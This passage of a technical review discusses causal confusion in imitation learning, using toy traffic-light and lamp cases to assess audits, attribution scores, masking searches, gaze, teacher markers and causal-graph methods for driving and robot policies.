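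Removing a cue is no simpler than setting it against another. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, discuss an earlier finding that networks lose more accuracy when researchers disrupt shape than when they blur texture. They argue that the two alterations had destroyed different amounts of useful information. When they matched the alterations on an estimate of the information destroyed, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from the blur, the opposite of the earlier finding. Their estimate relies on a hand-designed set of image features, so it is an assumption too.

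Using both kinds of test therefore makes sense. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) has separate test sets for matching cues, conflicting cues, suppressed texture and a suppressed object.

### Redundant cues

A policy can rely on a group of features and still not react when one of them disappears. Suppose a junction has two enforcement lamps, both wired to the signal, and the policy brakes when at least two of the three lights are on. If an auditor removes any one of the three at a red light, the policy still brakes, so testing one feature at a time would suggest that it responds to none of them. If the auditor removes both lamps, the car drives through the red light.

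Removing pairs of features would expose this policy's reliance, but another policy can spread its reliance over larger groups. With 20 features there are 190 pairs, 1,140 triples, and more than a million subsets in all. In practice, the auditor has to use the records to find features that vary together and then remove or change them as a group.

### Attribution scores and shuffled columns

Attribution methods summarise many perturbations as one score per feature, often drawn as a heat map. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every such method makes assumptions, such as what it means for a feature to be absent. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

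A feature's Shapley value, one of the best-known scores, is how much the expected output changes when that feature is revealed, averaged over all possible orders of revealing the features one at a time. The conditional version fills in the features not yet revealed from rows that match the input on those already revealed, while the marginal version fills them in from all rows.

Janzing and colleagues give an example with two features that are always equal and a function that uses only one of them. The conditional version still gives credit to the unused feature. Extending the example to the four policies, at a red light in Case 2 with the light red half the time, gives these scores:

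| The policy brakes if | Conditional score (light / lamp) | Marginal score (light / lamp) |
|---|---|---|
| the light is red | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.50 / 0 |
| the lamp is on | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0 / 0.50 |
| either is true | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.25 / 0.25 |
| both are true | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.25 / 0.25 |

The conditional scores are the same for all four policies because the method uses only recorded combinations. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) recommends the marginal version, which it calls interventional, for explaining the model itself. The marginal version does better here, though it still can't distinguish the "either" policy from the "both" policy. It does better only because it queries the policy on combinations missing from the records, so in images it has all the problems of edited pictures.

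Shuffling the lamp column has the same weakness. It changes none of the "light" policy's outputs and half of the "lamp" policy's. For "either" and "both", it changes a quarter. An analyst who saw only that figure couldn't tell "either", which stops at green lights, from "both", which runs red ones. The individual outputs for the two missing combinations would distinguish them.

### An audit of driving planners

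Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, try to answer both audit questions for driving planners, which turn camera images into a path for the next few seconds. The planners they study represent each detected object by a separate vector. The method deletes one vector at a time and measures how far the planned path moves. It then compares this influence with a physical estimate of whether the object could matter:

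plausibility = detection confidence × max(overlap with the car's path, urgency of a collision) × weight for the type of object

The audit score is

influence × (1 − plausibility) × (1 + λ × variation between environments)

where λ is an adjustable weight. The method sets the score to zero for any object with high plausibility and flags an object if its score is above 0.5. A repair step then deletes the flagged objects before the planner chooses its path.

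Guo and colleagues test planners with three families of perturbation:

- **Spurious:** they delete or insert an object that cannot matter, and the plan should stay the same.
- **Causal link:** they change an object that does matter, for example by making the car in front brake, and the plan should respond in the right direction.
- **Distribution shift:** they change the appearance of the scene, for example from day to night, and the plan should stay the same.

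The first test used 400 artificial scenes and a mock planner with two built-in shortcuts. The planner braked for mailboxes in every scene and for billboards only in sunny scenes. The table shows how well different methods identified the objects that triggered these shortcuts. Precision is the share of a method's flagged objects that were shortcut objects, and recall is the share of all shortcut objects that it flagged.

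| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Influence on the plan only | 0.34 | 0.92 |
| Physical plausibility only | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| Invariance across environments only | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Combined score | 0.95 | 0.89 |

Influence alone flagged real hazards along with the mailboxes, since it measures only what the planner responds to. The invariance test missed the mailboxes because the planner braked for them in every environment.

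The combined score did well partly because the benchmark fits its assumptions. The shortcut objects are static and mostly off the car's path, and the plausibility formula treats such objects as irrelevant. But real drivers respond to some static objects beside or above the road. In Case 2, the formula would give zero plausibility to both the lamp and the traffic light, so it couldn't help decide between them.

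Guo and colleagues say this outside information is needed because two observational signals, perturbation sensitivity and invariance, "both fail under the same faithfulness assumption". This conflates separate problems. Perturbing a planner shows what it responds to, and this requires no faithfulness assumption. The guarantee for invariant causal prediction doesn't assume faithfulness either. But neither method can supply information about the driver that the records lack.

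Guo and colleagues' most useful finding is that a repair can make an obvious stability test uninformative. The test deletes every physically implausible object and checks whether the plan changes. If the repair has already deleted those objects, the test deletes nothing, and the score is 1.00 whether or not the repair helped. All four of their mock planners got exactly this score.

They replaced the test with one that inserts a new irrelevant object after choosing the repair rule. On the default mock planner, the results were as follows:

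| Repair | Stability, flawed test | Stability, inserted object | Objects deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.797 | 0.822 | none |
| Delete all implausible objects | 1.000 | 0.993 | 67% |
| Delete flagged objects | 0.983 | 0.969 | 13% |

The corrected test lowers the scores of both repairs only slightly here, although the gap reached 0.064 for a planner with stronger shortcuts. Deleting all implausible objects still gives the highest stability, and on this benchmark it didn't weaken the response to real hazards. But 72% of the objects it deletes had never influenced the planner, so its stability score is weak evidence of which shortcuts the planner had.

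Guo and colleagues then audited SparseDrive, a publicly available planner, on 81 frames of real driving. Deleting a physically relevant object moved the plan 9.5 times as far, on average, as deleting an irrelevant one. In a typical frame, deleting the most influential irrelevant object moved the plan about as far as deleting an average relevant object (0.048 against 0.046). They take this as evidence of occasional serious confusion, but they are comparing the largest of dozens of values with an average. Some large values would appear by chance, and deleting a vector can itself disturb the network.

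The repair raised SparseDrive's stability from 0.887 to 0.896. Guo and colleagues had to measure this with the flawed test because real frames have no labels for which objects are irrelevant, and they acknowledge that the test overstates the effect. The gain is weak evidence that the repair helped. The average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path also grew, from 0.89 to 0.96 metres. The method tests objects one at a time, so it can miss a shortcut that relies slightly on each of many objects. Guo and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

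### What an auditor can report

The wording of an audit should match the evidence behind it. In Case 2, for example:

| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| The driver's records | The light and the lamp matched in all 2,000 rows. | The driver responds to the light. |
| Error rates in several towns | The policy agrees with the driver in 95% of rows in each town. | The policy will brake at a red light when the lamp is off. |
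| Policy input tests | The policy braked in 98 of 100 test images with a red light and the lamp off. | The policy brakes for the driver's reasons. |

An auditor who has only records can also report conclusions that depend on stated assumptions. In Case 1, the auditor can report that, if the records are faithful, the lamp has no direct effect on the driver. Omitting the assumption would overstate the finding. Reporting "We found no spurious correlates" would be worse, because it implies that the auditor could have found them all.

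A careful report would list the ties that held in every row and give the number of rows. A match in all 2,000 rows doesn't prove that the wire is perfect. If the rows are independent, a mismatch rate of up to about 0.15% is compatible with the data at 95% confidence. Consecutive video frames are far from independent, so the true limit is higher. The report would also list ties with a few exceptions, with the number of exceptions, since even ten such rows may be enough to distinguish a cause from its copy.

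The report should also describe how the auditor changed the inputs, which features changed together, and which version of the policy was tested. Similarly, Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for attribution studies so that readers can see the assumptions behind a score.

The remaining gap calls for an explicit assumption. A defensible summary of Case 2 might run like this:

The signal and the roadside lamp matched in all 2,000 rows from all towns. In test photographs where they differed, this version of the policy braked for the signal and ignored the lamp. We cannot tell from the records which one the drivers responded to. We assume it was the signal, because traffic law requires drivers to stop for it. If that assumption is wrong, the policy will behave differently from the drivers wherever the lamp fails.

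## Interventions and outside knowledge that can separate cause from correlate

In Case 2, an engineer who doesn't want to assume that drivers respond to the signal can disconnect the wire and turn the lamp off at a red light. The light model predicts that 95% of drivers will brake, and the lamp model predicts 5%. Each driver who brakes multiplies the odds in favour of the light model by 0.95/0.05 = 19, so three multiply them by 6,859.

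In Case 3, the engineer can toss a coin to decide whether the lamp is on. Without the coin, an engineer who tended to switch the lamp on when the road was busy would make traffic a new common cause. On average, it takes 20 to 25 trials with the coin to shift the odds between the siren model and the lamp model by a factor of 1,000.

The experiment assumes that switching the lamp affects drivers only through the lamp. This would be false if, for example, a technician on a ladder beside it made people slow down whether it was on or off. The experiment also assumes that its drivers respond as the drivers in the archive did. It requires access to the road and willing drivers, and some features, such as pedestrians, can't be manipulated safely. In Case 1, where the records already suggest that the light is the cause, the same experiment removes the need to assume faithfulness.

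### Searching over masks

Testing features one at a time is slow when there are dozens of them. De Haan and colleagues instead train one network that contains a policy for every possible set of causes. For each training example, the algorithm sets each feature to zero with probability 1/2, and the network learns to predict the expert's action from the remaining features. The network also receives a list of which features were hidden, so it can tell a hidden feature from one whose value is actually zero.

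After training, each fixed set of tosses, or mask, gives one policy, so with n features the network contains 2^n policies. There are then two ways to search for the best mask.

The first way uses returns, the total reward from each episode. The algorithm picks a mask, runs the policy with that mask for an episode, and fits a linear regression of the returns so far on the masks. It then picks the next mask, favouring those with higher predicted returns. Suppose the brake-light car gets a return of 1 for a drive on which it stops for pedestrians and 0 otherwise. The policy that sees only pedestrians gets 1, while the policies that see only the light, both or neither get 0. Across these four masks, keeping the pedestrian raises the average return by 0.5 and keeping the light lowers it by 0.5, so the search settles on the pedestrian alone. With 30 features, there are about a billion masks, but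 the regression needs only 30 weights and a constant because it assumes that the features' contributions to the return add up.

On MountainCar and Hopper, where the planted nuisance variable was the previous action, this search found the correct causes within tens of episodes. Generative adversarial imitation learning needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper. For the three Atari games, de Haan and colleagues first trained a separate network to compress each screen into 30 or 50 numbers. The search then produced policies that did as well as those trained without the planted digit on Pong and UpNDown, and it improved the results on Enduro. When they resampled the numbers that the search had rejected in Pong, the digit changed while the ball and paddles stayed the same.

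The second way is to ask the expert. The masked policies act in the environment, and the algorithm selects the states where they disagree most about which action to take. The expert supplies an action for each of these states, and the search favours masks whose policies match the expert's answers. In the car example, some of the policies would fail to brake for a pedestrian. This would produce frames that a competent driver's records don't contain, where a pedestrian is ahead and the light stays off for longer than a moment.

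On MountainCar and Hopper, a small number of expert queries again identified the correct causes, though the resulting policies got lower rewards than those found using returns. DAgger, a standard method that repeatedly retrains an imitator on the expert's answers, needed hundreds of queries to reach similar rewards on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. On Atari, expert queries were ineffective. De Haan and colleagues think this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect proxy for reward. That is plausible, since one wrong move in Pong can lose a point while many others make no difference.

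Both searches need features that are already separate. When the researchers mixed MountainCar's three inputs with a random rotation, the reward was −145 instead of −137 after 30 episodes, and −165 instead of −140 after 20 expert queries.

Returns also show which features improve performance, and these may differ from the features the expert used. Suppose the car in Case 3 earns a point whenever it brakes during a siren or keeps going without one. A policy that follows the lamp earns the point 90% of the time, while one that ignores it earns the point half the time. The search would therefore keep the lamp even though the driver ignores it, which is good for building a useful car but gives the wrong answer about the driver's reasons.

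In Case 2 the search fails for another reason. Policies can change the previous action, a nuisance variable, by acting differently, but a car's driving has no effect on the roadside lamp. The lamp therefore matches the signal in every state the policies reach. Policies that follow the lamp earn the same returns as policies that follow the signal, and the expert never sees a mismatch. Someone would have to cut the wire or edit the scene before either search could help.

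### Choosing the starting state

Experimenters can often choose how an episode begins even if they can't interfere later. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, use this to decide which features to hide from the imitator. They set the starting state at random, for example a cart's position and speed, and record the expert from there. For each feature in the first observation, the algorithm looks for a state variable that meets two conditions:

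- The state variable and the feature are statistically dependent.
- The state variable and one of the expert's next few actions are also dependent.

The algorithm masks a feature if no state variable meets both conditions, because any feature the expert responds to must carry information about the state, and that information must then show up in the expert's actions. Setting the state at random removes dependences between the state and an irrelevant feature that would otherwise arise from shared starting conditions.

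Pfrommer and colleagues test for dependence with Hoeffding's D, which can detect both linear and nonlinear relations. They prove that, with unlimited episodes, the algorithm almost surely never masks a true cause. The proof assumes that the causal structure stays the same over time, that the expert responds only to features derived from the state, and that the expert reacts within a fixed number of steps. It also needs faithfulness to infer dependence from a causal arrow, because another path could cancel a state variable's influence on the action.

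The theorem appears to need one more condition. It allows any starting distribution that gives every state some probability density, including a uniform one. Suppose an expert reads two dials and acts on the sum of their angles. If both angles start uniform and independent, the sum is equally likely to be any angle whatever the first dial shows, so neither dial on its own predicts the action. The algorithm would then mask both true causes. The proof seems not to cover this case because it sets one state variable and leaves the others at their natural distribution, whereas the experiment sets them all. A less symmetric starting distribution would fix the example.

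The experiments used two simulated tasks with the expert's previous action drawn on the screen. In CartPole, which involves balancing a pole on a cart, a square changed colour with the last force applied. In Reacher, which involves moving a two-jointed arm to a target, a red dot's position showed the last two torques. There were 1,000 expert episodes for CartPole and 2,000 for Reacher. The masked policy did substantially better than plain behavioural cloning on both tasks. On CartPole it came close to a policy trained with the square covered by hand, but on Reacher a gap remained, probably because the image encoder had not fully separated the dot from the rest of the picture.

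The first step has no previous action, so the simulator drew the square's colour and the dot's position at random. The algorithm examines features only at that step, before they correlate with the expert's action. This is legitimate for features that depend on past actions, and a real brake light would also be uncorrelated with the expert's action at the start of a trip. But the results provide little evidence about features that correlate with the expert's action from the first step.

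The lamps in Cases 1 and 2 are of that kind. Setting the signal at random changes both the lamp and whether the driver brakes, so the algorithm keeps the lamp in both cases. If the experimenters include the siren in the state they set in Case 3, the algorithm keeps that lamp too. It then keeps all the true causes but fails to remove any of the lamps.

The method needs an expert to perform the task from starting states that someone else has chosen, so it cannot work from archived demonstrations alone, though Pfrommer and colleagues describe it as avoiding expert queries.

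### Breaking the tie during collection

Researchers who have not yet recorded the demonstrations can plan them to prevent the confound. *Crossing* two features means recording every combination of their values, such as each instruction with each camera. *Randomising* a feature means setting it by chance in each demonstration, which is easier when there are many features. Crossing ten yes-or-no features requires 1,024 combinations, but researchers can randomise them by flipping a separate coin for each feature in each demonstration. Every demonstration then helps to estimate each feature's average effect.

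How much mixing is enough depends on the purpose. Suppose a random switch controls the Case 2 lamp in 5% of moments and the wire controls it in the rest. The lamp then disagrees with the signal in 2.5% of rows, or about 50 rows in 2,000. If the driver follows the signal in nearly all of those 50 rows, an analyst can be confident that the lamp is irrelevant. But an imitator in training that follows the lamp instead of the signal raises its error rate only from 5% to 7.25%. If the lamp is much easier to detect than the signal, a network might still rely on it for a long time. Randomising the lamp in every row would raise the error rate from following it to 50%.

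This resolves Case 2, and it resolves Case 3 as far as the driver's reasons are concerned. When the fire-station lamp is randomised, drivers brake half the time whether it is on or off. The imitator then has no input that indicates whether the siren is sounding, so the engineers would need to add a microphone.

When an expert's skill maintains the correlation, data collection has to disturb the expert's control. For example, someone could nudge the steering so that the data include moments when the car is off centre and the driver corrects it. This helps with the lane example, but it doesn't necessarily stop an imitator from copying past actions. The Grand Theft Auto study that de Haan and colleagues cite perturbed the expert's driving, and the policy with access to its own history still did worse than the one without it.

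Preference learning, in which a model learns from people's choices between two answers, has a similar remedy called tie training. It adds pairs that people judge equally good. If the model scores an answer as a weighted sum of its features, with weights w, it predicts that people choose the first answer with probability σ(w·d), where d is the difference between the two answers' features and σ is the logistic function. Treating a tie as a probability of one half gives the gradient

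(σ(w·d) − 1/2) · d

which is zero for every feature that has the same value in both answers. If one answer is longer and the two are otherwise alike, the tie pushes the weight on length towards zero. If both have the same flattering tone, the tie leaves the weight on tone alone. So the method shrinks only the spurious features that differ within the pairs, and the people who build the pairs have to think of those features first.

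The same limit applies in driving. Two pictures of a red light, one with the lamp on and one with it off, can teach an imitator to ignore the lamp if both are labeled "brake". But somebody has to know that "brake" is still the right label when the lamp is off. DILL's designers supplied the same kind of knowledge when they chose what to vary in its video clips.

### Instrumental variables

An instrument, which is connected to the action only through the feature it changes, works as a small experiment that happened without an experimenter.

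In the earlier linear version of Case 3, the lamp's brightness was X := N + U and the brake pressure was Y := U + M, where U is the hidden siren and N and M are separate noise terms. If N and U have equal variance, regressing the brake on the lamp gives a coefficient of 0.5, although the lamp has no effect. Now suppose N is the supply voltage and the fire station keeps a log of it. The instrumental estimate of the lamp's effect is

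cov(N, Y) / cov(N, X) = 0 / var(N) = 0

which is correct. Higher voltage makes the lamp brighter, but drivers don't brake harder.

The rival equation Y := X − N + M fits these records even when they include N, so the estimate is correct only if, as we assume, voltage has no direct effect on braking. This assumption is plausible for a lamp's power supply but much less plausible for most columns in a driving log.

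Shao and colleagues use the earlier part of a trajectory as an instrument, which requires no new data. The instrument is valid only if the hidden noise in the current action does not also affect that earlier part. A siren that sounds throughout the trajectory would violate this condition, because it would affect both the history and the action. A weak instrument also magnifies sampling error, because the estimate divides by a covariance near zero.

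In Case 2, the lamp can have no instrument while the wire is intact, because anything that changed the lamp without changing the signal would break the exact match between them.

### Starting from a causal graph

Other methods require someone to supply the causal graph. Given that graph, Kumor and colleagues' sequential π-backdoor criterion determines which recorded features an imitator should use for each action. A set of features passes if it d-separates the action from the outcome after the arrows leaving the action are deleted and later actions are set to follow the imitator's policy. With those arrows deleted, any remaining association would come from something other than the action's own effect, such as a hidden cause. An action that has no effect on the outcome needs no features.

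Case 3 does not meet the criterion. The siren affects both the driver's braking and whether braking is the right thing to do, and no recorded feature blocks that path, so no choice of features can guarantee that the imitator will do as well as the driver.

In Case 2, the light blocks the path, so the light alone passes the criterion. The light and the lamp together also pass, because the criterion concerns matching the expert where the graph holds, and the graph includes an intact wire. An imitator given both could still learn any of the four policies that fit the records. It is safer to read the direct causes off the graph and clone from the light alone. But the records could not confirm the arrow from light to brake. If someone drew it from the lamp instead, the method could not detect the error.

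*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) makes the approach practical for long tasks. Earlier algorithms return sets of features that keep growing over thousands of steps. Tagor and colleagues instead compute the sets on a short stretch of the graph and reuse them as a sliding window. They prove that this is correct if the same structure repeats at every step and no influence, hidden or recorded, reaches back further than the window.

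In one of their test tasks, a simulated ant robot walks through a maze in a hidden wind. The expert observes which way its body faces. The imitator doesn't, but it has a compass whose reading depends on both the body's direction and the wind. This makes the compass a collider, so conditioning on it creates an association between the expert's action and the wind. The graph has no arrow from the compass to any other variable, and the causal methods leave it out. A second task replaces the ant with a humanoid, the wind with earth tremors and the compass with a vibration sensor.

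The table gives the percentage of successful episodes when the wind or tremors differ from those in the demonstrations. With SQIL and IQ-Learn, the learner also practises in the environment.

| Task | Expert | Cloning, all features | Cloning, graph's features | SQIL, graph's features | IQ-Learn, graph's features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium maze | 87.6 | 0.0 | 77.9 | 90.7 | 84.3 |
| Ant, large maze | 55.9 | 0.0 | 39.8 | 45.0 | 58.9 |
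| Humanoid, medium maze | 33.8 | 5.4 | 10.4 | 24.7 | 19.1 |
| Humanoid, large maze | 7.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 |

SQIL and IQ-Learn also failed almost completely when given all features. But when the wind was the same as in the demonstrations, the versions with and without the compass earned similar returns, so an evaluation under those conditions would have missed the problem.

The ant results are striking but probably overstate the value of leaving out the compass. The causal versions also received a window of recent steps, while the others apparently saw only the current step, and the causal versions mostly did much worse without the window. In the large humanoid maze, the differences are within the margin of error. The expert's hidden sense of direction also violates the full condition for guaranteed imitation, as Tagor and colleagues acknowledge, so the good results there are empirical.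 The researchers also knew their graph was right because they had built the environments.

### Recording where the expert looks

Human experts reveal some of their reasons for acting by where they look, which takes them no extra effort. Banayeeanzade and colleagues recorded people's eye movements during 1,160 minutes of play on 15 Atari games and 71 minutes of simulated driving. Their method turns each gaze point into a blurred spot on the image and adds fainter spots for the moments just before and after. During training, a penalty pushes the network to be most active where the person was looking, and the finished policy runs without an eye tracker.

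The GABRIL method assumes that changing an irrelevant feature would not change where the expert looks. Banayeeanzade and colleagues note that this assumption can fail because people get distracted.

With the player's previous action displayed on the screen, GABRIL improved on behavioural cloning by an average of 27.1% and scored higher in 14 of the 15 games. Without that display, the average gain was 13.0%, so part of the benefit seems to come from better use of the image in general. The display still did considerable harm, since GABRIL with it scored lower than plain cloning without it in 11 of the 15 games.

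In the driving simulator, GABRIL improved on cloning by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on new ones. These figures come from only one trained model per method, so a different random seed might change them.

Gaze could help in Case 2 if the lamp stands well away from the signal, because drivers would look at the signal. But real enforcement lamps sit on the signal. The driving experiments used gaze spots with a standard deviation of 30, apparently in pixels, on images 320 pixels wide that covered 60 degrees. That standard deviation is nearly six degrees, or about three metres at a point 30 metres away, so a single spot would cover both lights. In Case 3, the driver presumably wouldn't look at the fire-station lamp, so GABRIL would discourage the imitator from using it, which matches the driver's reasons but removes the imitator's only clue.

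GABRIL is also not designed for causal confusion across time. Gaze shows where in an image the driver finds information, but not whether the driver uses it to judge the road ahead or the car's last movement.

### Asking the expert to point

People can also state the reasons for their actions. In *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025), a teacher sticks small markers on the objects that matter and describes the task aloud while guiding a robot arm. Software finds the marked or mentioned objects in the camera images and blacks out everything else. The robot learns its policy from these images, with an extra loss that makes it encode the markers' positions. A second network then learns to extract the same features from ordinary images, so the robot can work without markers.

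Dai and colleagues tested this on four kitchen tasks with spurious correlations built into the demonstrations. For instance, a yellow cup always stood behind the red button that the robot had to press, and a tomato can was always present when it had to stir vegetables. They trained on 10 or 20 demonstrations per task and removed these correlations in the tests. CIVIL succeeded significantly more often than two alternatives, one of which also received information about the relevant objects.

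The second training stage could reintroduce the correlate. Suppose the blacked-out images in Case 2 show only the signal. The second network receives the whole picture and is trained to reproduce what the first network extracted. In every training picture the lamp matches the signal, so the second network could do this perfectly by reading the lamp.

CIVIL has an optional step that can prevent this. The teacher collects extra images with the objects in new positions, and marks and describes them as before, but doesn't demonstrate what to do. If the button appears away from the yellow cup in these images, the second network can no longer use the cup to locate it. The images take little effort to collect because they only need to record what matters in a scene. For Case 2, the teacher would have to photograph a junction with the wire disconnected, but nobody would need to drive through it.

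A user study gives some idea of how much teaching time markers and speech take. Ten participants, eight of whom had interacted with robots before, had five minutes to teach a robot to put a cup under a coffee machine. They gave about 11 demonstrations without markers and speech, or about nine with them. The researchers pooled the data and trained each method on seven minutes' worth. CIVIL succeeded in more than 77% of tests and behavioural cloning in about 40%. The other objects on the table were in random positions, so this is evidence that CIVIL learns efficiently, but not that it overcomes a confound that holds in every demonstration.

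The method depends on people knowing why they act, but skilled people often can't explain what they do. Even an incomplete explanation can help. A driver in Case 3 couldn't put a marker on the siren, but could say "I brake when I hear a siren", and the engineers would then know to install a microphone.

### What pretraining can supply

Large pretrained models might make some of this unnecessary. Their training text includes the fact that drivers stop at red lights, and probably that engineers wire small lamps to signals for the police. It also includes traffic laws, wiring instructions and reports of experiments, so it contains more than correlations. A policy built on such a model could therefore start with a strong preference for the signal. In the Bayesian rule from earlier, pretraining changes the prior odds, which determine the answer when the records fit both explanations equally well.

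A model can have this knowledge without acting on it. The driving models in *CausalDriveBench* planned actions that didn't match their verbal reasoning. The pretrained robot policies that Gerigk and colleagues compared differed widely in how much they relied on the camera viewpoint.

Pretrained image features alone did not solve the problem for Dai and colleagues either. In one simulated task, a robot had to open a drawer if a bulb was lit and move a sliding door if it wasn't. A policy built on CLIP, a network pretrained on images and their captions, did poorly, while plain behavioural cloning did well. They suggest that CLIP's training on real photographs transferred badly to simulated images, so the policy may have failed more because it couldn't detect the bulb's state than because it hadn't learned that the bulb mattered.

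It may be more reliable to ask the pretrained model a direct question, such as which objects at a junction drivers respond to, and use its answer to choose the mask or draw the graph. Engineers can then read the assumption, dispute it and test whether the finished policy follows it. This takes very little work, and for Case 2 the answer would almost certainly be right.

General knowledge is weaker evidence about particular experts. If a tree hides the signal at one junction, local drivers may have learned to watch the lamp on the pole instead. Text about drivers in general would still suggest that they watch the signal, and the records would be consistent with either explanation. An engineer would have to visit the junction or ask one of the drivers to find out.
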